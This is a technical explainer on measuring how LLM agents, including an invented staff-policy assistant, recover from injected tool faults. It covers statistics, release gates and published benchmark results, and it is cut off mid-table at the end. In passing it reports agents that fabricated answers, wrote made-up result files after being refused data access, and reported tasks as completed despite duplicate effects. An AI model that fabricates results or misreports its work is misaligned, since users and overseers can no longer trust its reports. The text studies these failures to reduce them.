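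These Wilson intervals treat the 160 questions as a random sample and estimate the system's expected accuracy on similar ones. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this from accuracy on a fixed set of questions. The 160 questions aren't a random sample of what employees ask, though, because the tester kept only those that the clean system answers reliably.

### Did a fix help?

The developers now change the prompt, and the tester repeats the round with the same questions and the same fault.

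| | Fabrication after the fix | No fabrication after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication before the fix | 8 | 12 |
| No fabrication before the fix | 4 | 136 |

Fabrications fell from 20 to 12. A standard test that treats the two rounds as unrelated samples would give a *p*-value of about 0.14, meaning that if the fix did nothing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. But both rounds used the same questions, so the tester can compare results question by question. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it removes much of the noise.

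The McNemar test does this for yes-or-no results and uses only the 16 questions whose result changed. If the fix had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of four or fewer heads in 16 tosses is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. Doubling this to cover both directions gives an exact *p*-value of 0.077, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

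In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) consider this exact version too cautious and prefer the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives a *p*-value of 0.049, just below the threshold. A team that chose its test after seeing the data could therefore report whichever conclusion it wanted.

In either case, the improved assistant still fails the release criterion. With 12 fabrications, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 12.7%. The tester should also read the four new fabrications, because the fix may have caused them.

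### Repeated runs and many faults

The tester planned five runs per question, which makes 800 answers per fault. Suppose 100 of them are fabrications, again 12.5%. The Wilson interval for 100 out of 800 is much narrower, from 10.4% to 15.0%. But if the assistant fabricates on the same 20 questions every time, the extra runs add no information about other questions, and the interval should still be 8.2% to 18.5%.

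Some published intervals have this problem. For example, Do Rosario and colleagues report that in 9 of 54 trials, their company's product answered when it should have declined, with an interval of 9.0% to 28.7%. The 54 trials were 18 questions asked three times each, and results hardly changed between repeats. Counting each question once, with three violations in 18, would give an interval of 5.8% to 39.2%. The researchers do use question counts to compare their product with OpenAI's, and they find no detectable difference.

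One remedy is to average each question's five runs and calculate the uncertainty from the 160 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions, keeping each question's variants together. Questions that rely on the same document can also fail together, as the 40 questions about the leave policy might. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large.

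Repeated runs are still useful, up to a point. In Miller's example, with questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, five runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by 53% compared with one run, and unlimited runs would reduce it by only 67%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that neither more runs nor more questions remove the uncertainty from the choice of prompt or judge.

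Testing many faults raises the chance of a false positive. If a fix has no effect and the tester checks it against ten faults at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, assuming independent tests. Holm's correction keeps this chance to at most 5%. The tester sorts the ten *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. If the mid-*p* value of 0.049 were the smallest of the ten, it would be far from significant, because it would have to be below 0.005.

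Trying many versions of a system until one passes has the same effect. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a study of methods for releasing randomised data, simulated 20 candidates with three requirements each. At least one invalid candidate passed in 44.0% of trials with separate tests, compared with 1.94% with Holm's correction. Comparing the observed scores directly with the limits let an invalid candidate pass in every trial.

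### The cost of a strict release gate

A release gate is a set of tests that a new version has to pass before users get it. The gate can let a bad version through (a miss) or block a good one (a false alarm). Requiring a pass on every fault reduces misses but increases false alarms. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates that if good versions have a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, only 60% of them pass all ten.

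Allowing a few failed tests can work better than requiring every test to pass. In one of Pollanen's examples, there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, and a bad candidate passes each test 30% of the time. With 20 independent tests, a gate that requires 15 passes keeps almost every good candidate, and more than 99% of the candidates it approves are good. Requiring all 20 passes would discard 64% of the good ones. But this works only if the tests fail independently. At a moderate correlation of 0.3, only 86% of approved candidates are good, even if all 20 passes are required. Tests of the policy assistant are probably correlated, because several faults remove the same passages. Pollanen also warns against including mandatory requirements in such a count, so a leak of personal data must still block the release.

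Zeloni and colleagues simulated a gate that compares a new version with the old one. With 200 test cases per version, a simple comparison of scores released a version that was five points worse 29.3% of the time. A statistical gate that also accounted for chance released it 22.2% of the time, but held back 23.8% of versions that were no worse than the old one. With 20 cases per version, the statistical gate released 33.0% of the worse versions and held back 48.6% of those that were no worse.

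With error rates like these, a gate should have more outcomes than pass and fail. Zeloni and colleagues also allow "manual review" and "not evaluable", so missing data or a broken judge can never produce a pass. For the policy assistant, a person could review any version whose interval includes the 10% limit. After a false alarm, the personnel department would spend perhaps an afternoon reading answers, while a miss could mislead employees for weeks.

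The team can test the gate before relying on it. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a gate for systems that handle support tickets. Its developers tested it by removing key safety rules from the prompt, and it blocked the altered version on both of their datasets. The tester of the policy assistant can do the same by deleting the instruction to admit when information is missing, and should also submit the current version several times as if it were new, because any block would be a false alarm.

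## Defining recovery and comparing ways to achieve it

A release gate checks the answers a system gives during a fault, but a fault can also cause harm after it ends. Suppose the example policy assistant's staff database drops rows for an hour before administrators repair it. If the assistant stored an answer during that hour, it may keep giving that answer for days, even though every component works again.

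"The system recovered" can mean that it reached an acceptable result while the fault lasted, that its score returned to normal after the fault ended, or that no damage remained in its stored data. A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other two.

### Testing during the fault, after it, and in the stored data

To test recovery during the fault, the tester runs the reference questions with the fault on, excludes runs in which the fault was never triggered, and applies the agreed pass criteria to the rest. The recovery rate is the share of these remaining runs that pass. If an honest failure counts as a pass, the tester should report those runs separately from correct answers, since the employee still has no answer.

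Testing recovery after the fault requires a system that keeps its data between questions, as the live one does. The response cache, which was off for the other tests, has to be on.

1. Run the 160 questions without the fault, then empty the cache so that it can't supply right answers in the next round.
2. Switch on the fault and run the questions again.
3. Remove the fault and check with a direct query that it is gone.
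4. Run the questions again without restarting or clearing anything, and repeat this at fixed intervals.
5. Clear the caches and conversation histories and run the questions once more.

Suppose the tester does this with LEAVE-01, the fault that removes the last row of each leave record.

| Round | Correct answers out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | 157 |
| During the fault | 139 |
| Just after its removal | 147 |
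| After clearing the caches | 158 |

Between the first and third rounds, 11 answers changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The score recovered only when the tester cleared the caches, which suggests that the caches still held wrong answers from the faulted round. If the score had stayed low, the tester would have checked the search index and the assistant's long-term memory next.

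To look for lasting damage, the tester copies every database, cache, memory and other store the assistant can write to, both before and after the faulted round, and lists the differences. Each difference should be traceable to a task. A request to book a day of leave should add exactly one row, and a question about leave should add none. Some damage shows up only for one person, so if the assistant has wrongly stored in memory that an employee has ten unused days, the tester has to ask again from that employee's account. The tester then runs the company's normal clean-up procedure, makes a new copy and compares it with the first.

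### How ToolMaze measures recovery

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of how agents recover from tool faults. Its 400 tasks require agents to use simulated tools in sequence, such as looking up a share price, converting it into euros and sending the result. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, which are either explicit or silent, and either transient or persistent.

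The fault is tied to a step of the task rather than to a particular tool. If two tools can do the same step, whichever one the agent tries first fails, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck. Each model also receives the same faulty reply.

ToolMaze has three measures. Let *N* be the number of runs and *F* the number in which the fault was triggered. For each run, *s* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not, and *r* is 1 if it responded validly to the fault and 0 if not. Valid responses are retrying after a transient fault, using another route, and stopping when no route is left.

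- Task success rate = (sum of *s* over all runs) / *N*
- Perturbation recovery rate = (sum of *r* over runs with a triggered fault) / *F*
- Cost of one run with a triggered fault = 1 − *s* × *c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*)
- Recovery cost = (sum of these costs) / *N*

Here *c* is the number of tool calls from the first faulty reply to the end of the run, and *c*\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. A perfect recovery scores 0 and a failed run scores 1.

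Suppose the policy assistant makes ten runs and the fault is triggered in eight. It gives a valid response in six of those eight and completes the task in five. It also completes the task in both runs without a triggered fault. Its task success rate is 7/10, or 70%, and its recovery rate is 6/8, or 75%. Of the five completed runs with a triggered fault, four use the minimum of three calls and one uses six, giving that run a recovery cost of 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Each of the three failed runs counts as 1, so the recovery cost over all ten runs is (0.5 + 3)/10 = 0.35.

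Testers comparing systems should divide by *F*, because dividing by *N* makes agents that seldom reach the fault look efficient. With persistent silent faults, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had a recovery cost of 69% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recovery cost of 92%, although Claude completed more tasks (6% against 2%). The formulas imply that at most 71% of Qwen's runs reached the fault, compared with at least 92% of Claude's.

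The recovery rate can also be much higher than the success rate. On the most complex tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded validly to 79% of explicit transient faults but completed only 48% of the tasks. It completed 49% without any faults, so the low success rate was mostly due to the difficulty of the tasks.

The averages below are for nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| Fault | Valid response | Recovery rate |
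|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | Retry | 81% |
| Explicit, persistent | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| Silent, transient | Notice the error and retry | 28% |
| Silent, persistent | Notice the error, then use another tool or stop | 18% |

Recovery from less obvious silent faults would probably be even rarer. Zhu and colleagues deliberately used silent faults that common sense was enough to detect, such as a negative price or a count of ten items beside an empty list.

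The warning itself made a large difference. It told agents to check whether values were reasonable and to stop and report if no approach worked. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate under explicit transient faults rose from 49% to 76%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's under silent transient faults rose from 7% to 43%. But RetryRealistic's instruction against inventing values didn't help with partial data, probably because half a table can look complete, whereas ToolMaze's faulty replies contain visible errors.

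### Matching the action to the error

The right action depends on what went wrong. An agent that always retries will recover from a brief outage but waste calls repeating a request it doesn't have permission to make.

| Action | When it is right | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same call | The fault may clear, and repeating the call is safe | The staff database is briefly overloaded |
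| Correct the call | The error shows what to change | The database requires "leave_year" instead of "year" |
| Switch source | This source can't supply the data, but another permitted one can | The leave policy is missing, but the staff handbook repeats the rule |
| Stop and report | No permitted source is left | The employee may not see the requested record |

Some error messages don't show whether a fault is temporary or permanent. ToolMaze treats status 404, "not found", as persistent, but *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) leaves it unclassified because services use it for both temporary and permanent conditions. A missing file may have moved, in which case the agent should look for it.

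Agents often fail to stop when they should. In ToolMaze's simplest tasks, which offer no alternative tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded validly to 14% of explicit persistent faults with the standard prompt and 26% with the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose from 14% to 45% with the warning.

### Telling the agent what kind of error occurred

An error normally reaches the model as another tool result in a long conversation. Woo and colleagues tested whether 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, respond better when software presents the same error differently.

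In the first experiment, a transient error stayed in the tool result, and five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The failed call was then deleted from the conversation, and a note added to the user's message restated the call and the error and said that a retry should work. With this change, all six models retried every time.

Deleting the failed call also made Llama models much less likely to stop when an error was permanent. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of these cases with the original message but in only 2% after the deletion. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. They used this version in software that detects errors, classifies them by their wording and adds the note automatically.

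The table shows how many ToolMaze runs passed with and without that software. Three of the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the other two had 32 billion and 70 billion.

| Condition | Small, without notes | Small, with notes | Large, without notes | Large, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Transient explicit fault | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
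| Persistent explicit fault | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

The average gain over the two faults was 14.2 points for the small models and 10.5 for the large ones. These tasks had no alternative tool, so a pass with a persistent fault means only that the model stopped.

The software could have helped more if it had recognised more errors. It gave the right advice for 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest. A version that was told the exact type of each injected fault scored 17 to 19 points higher. This suggests the staff database should label its errors as temporary or permanent, so that other software doesn't have to guess from the wording.

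On Kraishan's 24 tasks, the notes made no measurable difference. Scores on the explicit errors changed by −1.1 points for the small models and +0.5 for the large ones. Agreement between the final state and the reference was already about 80% without the notes, and the software gave no advice about missing tools. The notes also could not help with corrupted values, because a call that appears to succeed leaves no error to restate.

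Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent six small tasks with each of two models. When the data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the notes. Without them, it reported the problem in seven runs and in the other five wrote a result file whose contents it could only have made up. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the case closely resembles that of an assistant that can't open an employee's record.

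### A retry that books the same day twice

Telling a model to retry is safe when the call only reads data. If the call changes something, a timeout doesn't show whether the change took place. For example, suppose an employee with eight unused days asks the policy assistant to book one day off. If the booking call times out, the employee may have eight days left or seven, and a retry could book a second day.

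1. The assistant sends the booking to the staff database.
2. The database adds a row for that day, which leaves seven unused days, and sends a confirmation.
3. The confirmation gets lost, and after 60 seconds the assistant's software reports a timeout.
4. The assistant sends the booking again.
5. The database adds a second row for the same day, which leaves six unused days, and this confirmation arrives.
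6. The assistant tells the employee that the day is booked.

The reply is true, but the employee has lost a day of leave. The tester has to count the rows to detect this. Asking the assistant how many days carry over wouldn't reveal it, because the limit is five days and the answer is therefore the same for six and seven unused days.

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an employee's carry-over to five days is idempotent, but adding a row is not. Software can make a booking safe to repeat by giving it an idempotency key, a unique label sent with every attempt at that booking. When the database receives a label it has already processed, it returns the earlier result without adding a row. This works only if the database supports idempotency keys.

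The other common safeguard is to check whether the first attempt worked before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines both safeguards. After an unclear result, its software waits, reads the current data, and retries with the same key only if the change is absent. The paper tests this in a simulation with a small Gemini model and two tasks. One task is to activate a customer and send one welcome message, and the other is to record an invoice. Each figure comes from 25 runs.

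| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates: plain retry | Runs with duplicates: check first | Successful runs: plain retry | Successful runs: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Success rates alone are not enough to judge recovery, because a run can succeed and still produce duplicates. In the invoice task at the high fault level, plain retries succeeded in 96% of runs but produced duplicates in 76%. The customer task's stated success condition doesn't count messages either, which may explain why every run with the safeguard succeeded even though 20% had duplicates.

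The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prompt for plain retries told the agent not to check the data and not to use keys. In a separate test, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues had the software check but never retry. This approach succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for plain retries, so checking seems to account for most of the gain.

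Checking whether a timed-out call succeeded can fail to prevent a duplicate if the check runs too early. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts before publishing again, but the first post appeared late, so the announcement was posted twice. The agent reported the task as completed. In another run, the same model included an idempotency key from the start and repeated the call without checking, which produced only one post.

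How the software builds the key also matters. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its content and the current time period. A retry in the next period would get a new key, and the database would treat it as a new booking. The software can avoid this by assigning a label to the employee's request once and storing it until the booking is settled.

### Preventing duplicates without knowing what happened

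Even when duplicates are impossible, the assistant may not know whether the booking exists. Xu separated these two problems by interrupting tool actions at fixed points, such as after the target had changed but before the agent's software had recorded the change. Xu replayed 96 stored model responses, so differences between versions came from the software, not the model. A record kept at the target showed what had actually happened.

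The full version of the software logs each action before sending it and uses idempotency keys. After a crash, it queries the target to find out what happened, a step Xu calls reconciliation.

| Version | Repeated changes after a crash or a replayed request | Outcome unknown after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions, without keys or reconciliation | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
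| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, keys prevented every duplicate, but the software never established whether the interrupted action had worked. In this state, the policy assistant would be unable to tell the employee truthfully whether the day was booked.

In another version, Xu removed the log and related functions. All 170 changes then became what the study calls orphaned effects, which are changes at the target without a completed entry in the software's own records. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 cases, compared with all 300 for the full version.

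Whether an action was repeated also depended on its type. When Xu lost or delayed the target's reply, the simpler versions repeated every action that added an alert or updated a ticket. Xu counts a second ticket update as a duplicate even if it leaves the same final value. The simpler versions never repeated a status change that was allowed only from a particular earlier status, because the target rejected the second request. The staff database could use the same rule by refusing a booking for a day that the employee already has off.

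With these safeguards, the full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete when it couldn't save evidence of it. When the tester made saving fail, this left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. For a leave booking, a delay of a second or so hardly matters, but someone has to deal with the unresolved cases.

All 7,513 trials on each operating system use the same 24 cases, and Xu built both the software and its target. The counts are therefore good evidence of what each safeguard does but not of how often other systems would produce duplicates.

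### Choosing the recovery action from the cause

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* describes software that identifies the probable cause of an error and picks an action. It retries after a timeout, repairs rejected arguments, searches again if a document is out of date, and consults another source if two disagree. It then verifies the result and stops when it reaches its limit on attempts.

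The main test used 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and no live model. The targeted method completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for plain retries, 93.8% for replanning the whole task, and 70.1% for a fixed sequence without recovery. Its advantage depended on how many recovery attempts each method could make.

| Recovery attempts allowed | Plain retries | Planning again | Targeted recovery |
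|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

With five attempts, plain retries do almost as well, probably because the test draws faults at random again for each attempt, so even an out-of-date document can be current on the next try. In the policy assistant, by contrast, last year's leave policy would still be there after five retries. The test therefore probably overstates how well plain retries cope with persistent faults.

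A separate experiment injected wrong but plausible tool outputs. The rate of undetected wrong answers was 0% for targeted recovery with its verifier, 17.6% for targeted recovery without it, and 13% to 16% for the other methods. The injected errors violated success criteria written for each task, and verifiers in everyday use rarely have such clear criteria.

When a live model chose the tools and wrote the answers, targeted recovery, plain retries and replanning each completed 30 of 30 runs. Either the tasks were too easy to show a difference, or the model compensated for the weaker methods.

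### A monitor that checks the agent's work

Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the agents in their RetryRealistic experiment. After an error appears, the monitor reviews every step and can advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that keeps failing.

Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary software searches the tool results for the answer's main figures and recalculates sums, averages and counts. If the answer contains no figure to check, the software prompts the agent to restate its result. A model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

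This division of work came from an earlier attempt in which a model simply judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

| Version | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Monitor without the final model check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

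The weakest agents gained most from the monitor. Correct results rose from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 55% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrications fell by 6.9 points, but correct results also fell by 5.7 points. Since the monitor was a stronger model than any of the agents, some of the improvement may come from its advice rather than from the checking itself. The monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps.

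With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor did not act in 224 of these 324 runs because no error had appeared. Checking figures against the tool results couldn't help either. If the leave record is missing its last row, the policy assistant's answer of "five" is still correct for the rows it received.

### Comparing the mechanisms on one system

In these studies, error notes added 14.2 points, the monitor added 10.7, and targeted recovery added 4.3 over plain retries. These gains can't be ranked because they were measured on different models, tasks and faults, and against baselines of very different quality. To choose between mechanisms, the tester has to try them on the same system with the same faults.

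For the policy assistant, the tester might compare the current version with three others: one that adds error notes, one that adds booking keys with a check, and one that adds a monitor.

| Fault | Error notes | Booking keys with a check | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief timeout while reading a record | Should help if the note identifies the fault as temporary | No effect | Should help |
| Permission refused | Should help the assistant stop | No effect | Should help the assistant stop |
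| Last row missing, without a clue | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Confirmation of a booking lost | May cause a duplicate by recommending a retry | Should prevent the duplicate | Little effect unless it reads the database |

Testing four versions against four faults, with 20 tasks per fault and five runs of each task per version, requires 1,600 runs. Running the same tasks without faults adds another 1,600. These are needed because a mechanism can also do harm when nothing is wrong, for example if a monitor rejects correct answers.

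All versions should get the same fault at the same call and the same number of retries. Otherwise, one may do better only because it had more attempts. For each version, the tester records correct answers, fabricated answers, failures the system reported, duplicate rows, and the extra calls and waiting time. The tester should also rerun the questions after removing the fault, because a mechanism that gets more answers right during an outage is a poor choice if it leaves wrong ones in the cache.

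## Checking that a recovery score measures recovery

Comparisons of recovery mechanisms score each version of a system as a percentage, but a high score doesn't prove that the system recovered from a fault. The fault may never have reached the system, or the scoring software may have accepted a wrong result.

### Planned, triggered and effective faults

Suppose a tester runs the hypothetical policy assistant 200 times, with the first query to the staff database set to time out. In 40 of those runs, the assistant answers from the documents and never queries the database.

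| Runs | Number | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout occurred | 160 | 96 | 60% |
| Timeout never occurred | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| All planned runs | 200 | 134 | 67% |

The recovery rate is 60%, excluding the 40 runs without a timeout because they had nothing to recover from. The 67% is the success rate with the injector switched on, and the tester should label it that way.

Confusing the overall success rate with the recovery rate can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second version queries the database less often, so the timeout occurs in only 100 of its 200 runs. It succeeds in 50 of those runs and in 95 of the other 100. Its overall success rate of 72.5% is better than the first version's 67%, but its recovery rate is only 50%.

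Untriggered runs can also make a system look worse than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, a test in which agents collect trade records from a simulated service that injects faults. In one task, where the service adds duplicate rows, GPT-4o began all 30 runs by requesting page 0. The pages start at 1, so the service rejected the request. In 14 runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1, received the rows and removed every duplicate. In the other 16, it kept repeating the rejected request and finally submitted an empty result. The resulting 47% success rate measures how often GPT-4o corrected its page number rather than how well it removed duplicates.

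In the RetryRealistic experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, the fault never fired in 118 of the 2,100 runs assigned one. The agents were correct in 45.6% of all 2,100 runs. Their accuracy in the 1,982 runs where the fault fired must therefore be between 42.4%, if all 118 other runs were correct, and 48.3%, if none were.

A triggered fault can change nothing, so testers also need to count effective faults, which are triggered faults that change what the next component receives. Kaynar and colleagues planned 324 runs with partial data. The fault triggered in 307 of them, but only 223 received altered data. Retrieval tests need a further count because a pipeline can absorb a fault that changed its data. Naveed and colleagues found that this happened with 46% of their injections.

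Counting only triggered runs can bias a comparison between two versions, because each version's behaviour determines which of its runs trigger the fault. If one version queries the staff database only for difficult questions, its triggered runs will be harder. The tester can reduce this bias by also comparing the versions on the questions where both encountered the fault.

### Whether the agent had any evidence of the fault

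If a tool falsely reports that it has saved a booking, an agent has no reason to doubt the report until it reads something that contradicts it. An agent that repeats the false report after reading the contradiction has failed in a different way from one that never checked. *SSCBench*, published by He and colleagues in October 2026, is designed to distinguish between these two failures.

The benchmark has 30 cases for each of four faults and uses the airline and retail parts of τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents.

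| Fault | Injected change | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | The return date of a round trip moves earlier | The outbound date in the same reply |
| Payment source | The type of payment changes | The payment identifier in the same reply, if the agent knows what it means |
| Item option | An ordered item shows the wrong option | The product record, once the agent knows which variant the customer ordered |
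| Suppressed write | The tool reports success but doesn't change the reservation | The reservation, if the agent reads it again |

Five agent configurations, based on two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, made 1,191 faulted runs. The fault triggered in 1,189 of them. Three configurations repeated their cases three times, but the main results use only the first run of each case.

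Evidence against a fault counts as valid only if it meets five conditions. Suppose the booking tool in the invented policy assistant reports success without saving the day of leave.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence that would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A source at least as reliable for this fact as the faulty one | A colleague's guess |
| Entity | The same person or thing | Another employee's leave record |
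| Scope | The same request and the same point in time | The leave record as it stood before the booking |
| Independence | Information that the fault has not altered to match | A confirmation email generated from the false success message |
| Sufficiency | Enough to contradict the false claim, given what the agent knows | The number of unused days, if the agent doesn't know the earlier number |

He and colleagues included a case only after showing that an agent could obtain valid counterevidence through normal tool calls before using the affected fact. Agents did this in some runs but not others, so the researchers recorded in each log the arrival of valid counterevidence and the first use of the fact, meaning the first message or tool call that depends on it. An agent adopts the fault if it treats the false information as true in at least one such message or tool call.

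For suppressed writes, the published counts and percentages give this breakdown:

| Counterevidence arrived | Runs | Runs in which the agent adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Agents adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but this rate overstates how often they ignored contradicting evidence. Only 44 of the 101 runs ever contained such evidence, and only 17 contained it before first use. Agents that had the evidence in time adopted the fault in 17 of 57 runs (30%). The other 84 adoptions happened because the agent hadn't reread the reservation before relying on it.

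Models with the same adoption rate can also behave differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the fault in every run, but DeepSeek never reread the reservation after the failed write, while GPT-5.6 Terra usually reread it too late. GPT-5.6 Luna had the evidence before first use in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault only once.

When He and colleagues removed an interface cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs with evidence before first use fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. A company could therefore get a large improvement without changing the model by having its software reread the leave record after every booking.

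Agents can fail to notice evidence that would help them recover. In the return-date cases, the same reply contained both the false date and the date that contradicted it, yet agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. For payment sources, they adopted the false type in 89 of 150 runs.

He et al. call these comparisons descriptive, since agents that check more may also be more careful in other ways. The rates come from four faults in two simulated businesses, so other systems will have different rates. Timing also varied within 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs of the same case on the same configuration, so a tester has to determine it separately for every run.

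### Preventing, correcting and repairing an error

An agent that adopts a false value may later correct itself. He et al. distinguish prevention (the agent avoids the error), revision (it stops asserting the false information) and repair (someone undoes the effects).

Suppose the policy assistant tells an employee that Friday is booked as leave and emails the manager to arrange cover. It then rereads the leave record, finds no booking and tells the employee so. The assistant failed to prevent the error but revised its statement. It has not repaired the error's effects, because the manager still expects the employee to be away.

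A test that checks only the agent's last statement can rank the worse performance higher. Among runs in which the agent accepted a suppressed write as successful, 26 of the 27 with late evidence ended with the agent no longer asserting the false success, while 14 of the 17 with early evidence ended with the agent still asserting it. The agents with late evidence look much better by this measure, although all of them had already relied on the false message. The early group also contains only failures, because it leaves out the 40 runs in which agents had the evidence and avoided the error.

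For item options, 20 of 32 agents that saw the evidence late still endorsed the wrong option at the end. Late evidence does not reliably lead to a correction, and whether it does depends on the fault. None of these figures measure repair, because that requires checking the database, sent messages and any other outside effects.

### How well automated judges find the error

Reading logs by hand takes time, so testers may want software to decide whether and where an agent adopted a fault. He et al. compared seven automated settings with human labels for 120 faulted runs. In 86 runs, all three reviewers identified a step where the agent first treated false information as true, and they chose the same step in 84 of them.

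The best automated setting, an adapted version of the diagnosis tool AgentRx, found the exact step in 45 of 88 runs, or 51%. An ordinary LLM judge found it in 34%. Giving that judge a description of the fault and of the evidence against it raised its success rate to 49%. Its F1 score for deciding whether the agent had adopted the fault also rose, from 0.64 to 0.82.

Even with the description, the judge often reported adoption when a fault was merely present. It flagged 16 of the 20 graded runs in which the agent encountered the fault but did not adopt it, compared with 5 of 32 runs without a fault. A tester who relied on this judge would count most successful recoveries as failures.

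The adapted AgentRx made a different error. It recognised about 90% of adoptions when the log contained counterevidence, early or late, but only 9% when the log contained none, probably because a log without contradictions looks normal to a judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread the reservation, so it would have appeared far more reliable than it was.

Software does better when it starts from the known fault. The procedure designed by He et al., which looks for the affected fact and anything derived from it, matched the human verdict on adoption in 111 of 120 runs. The tester of the policy assistant can do the same because the injector's log contains the deleted row. If losing that row raises the number of unused days from three to ten, software can search the assistant's messages and tool calls for "ten" and for results calculated from it, and a person can check the unclear cases.

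### Agreement on actions that all fail

A score can also be stable without showing that recovery works. To find which action gives a stuck agent the best chance of success, a developer could try each action several times, then repeat the test to see whether the same action wins. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same action can win each time even if almost nothing works.

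Xu and colleagues used 12 failed command-line tasks, each frozen where an earlier agent had left it. Three versions of GPT-5.6 continued from there by retrying, verifying the current result or replacing the agent. Each model tried each action eight times per task, for 864 runs in total. The researchers split each action's eight attempts into two halves and recorded the best action in each half, including ties. Set agreement is the share of comparisons in which both halves gave the same set of best actions.

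These are the results with one attempt per action on each side of the comparison:

| Model | Set agreement | Every action failed on both sides | Success of the chosen actions in new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.4% | 85.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.6% | 77.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.4% | 70.8% | 8.3% |

If all three actions fail, they tie for best with a score of zero. If they all fail again, they tie again, which counts as agreement. All of Luna's matches came about this way. With four attempts per action, ties became rarer, so Luna's agreement fell to 66.7%, but the success rate stayed at 1.4%.

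The 1.4% is a poor estimate of how well Luna can recover. In 487 of the 864 runs across the three models, the model broke the test's communication protocol, and most of these runs never reached the program that checks the work. The test also had only 12 tasks, so the 95% interval for Luna's agreement is wide, from 72.9% to 95.8%. These problems don't weaken the objection to the measure, which Xu and colleagues also prove mathematically.

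#### Why the winners don't reveal the success rate

Suppose action A succeeds 90% of the time and action B 80%. In another system, the rates are 20% and 10%. Both actions cost the same, every attempt either succeeds or fails, and the attempts are independent. One attempt with each action has these possible results:

| Result | Rates of 90% and 80% | Rates of 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
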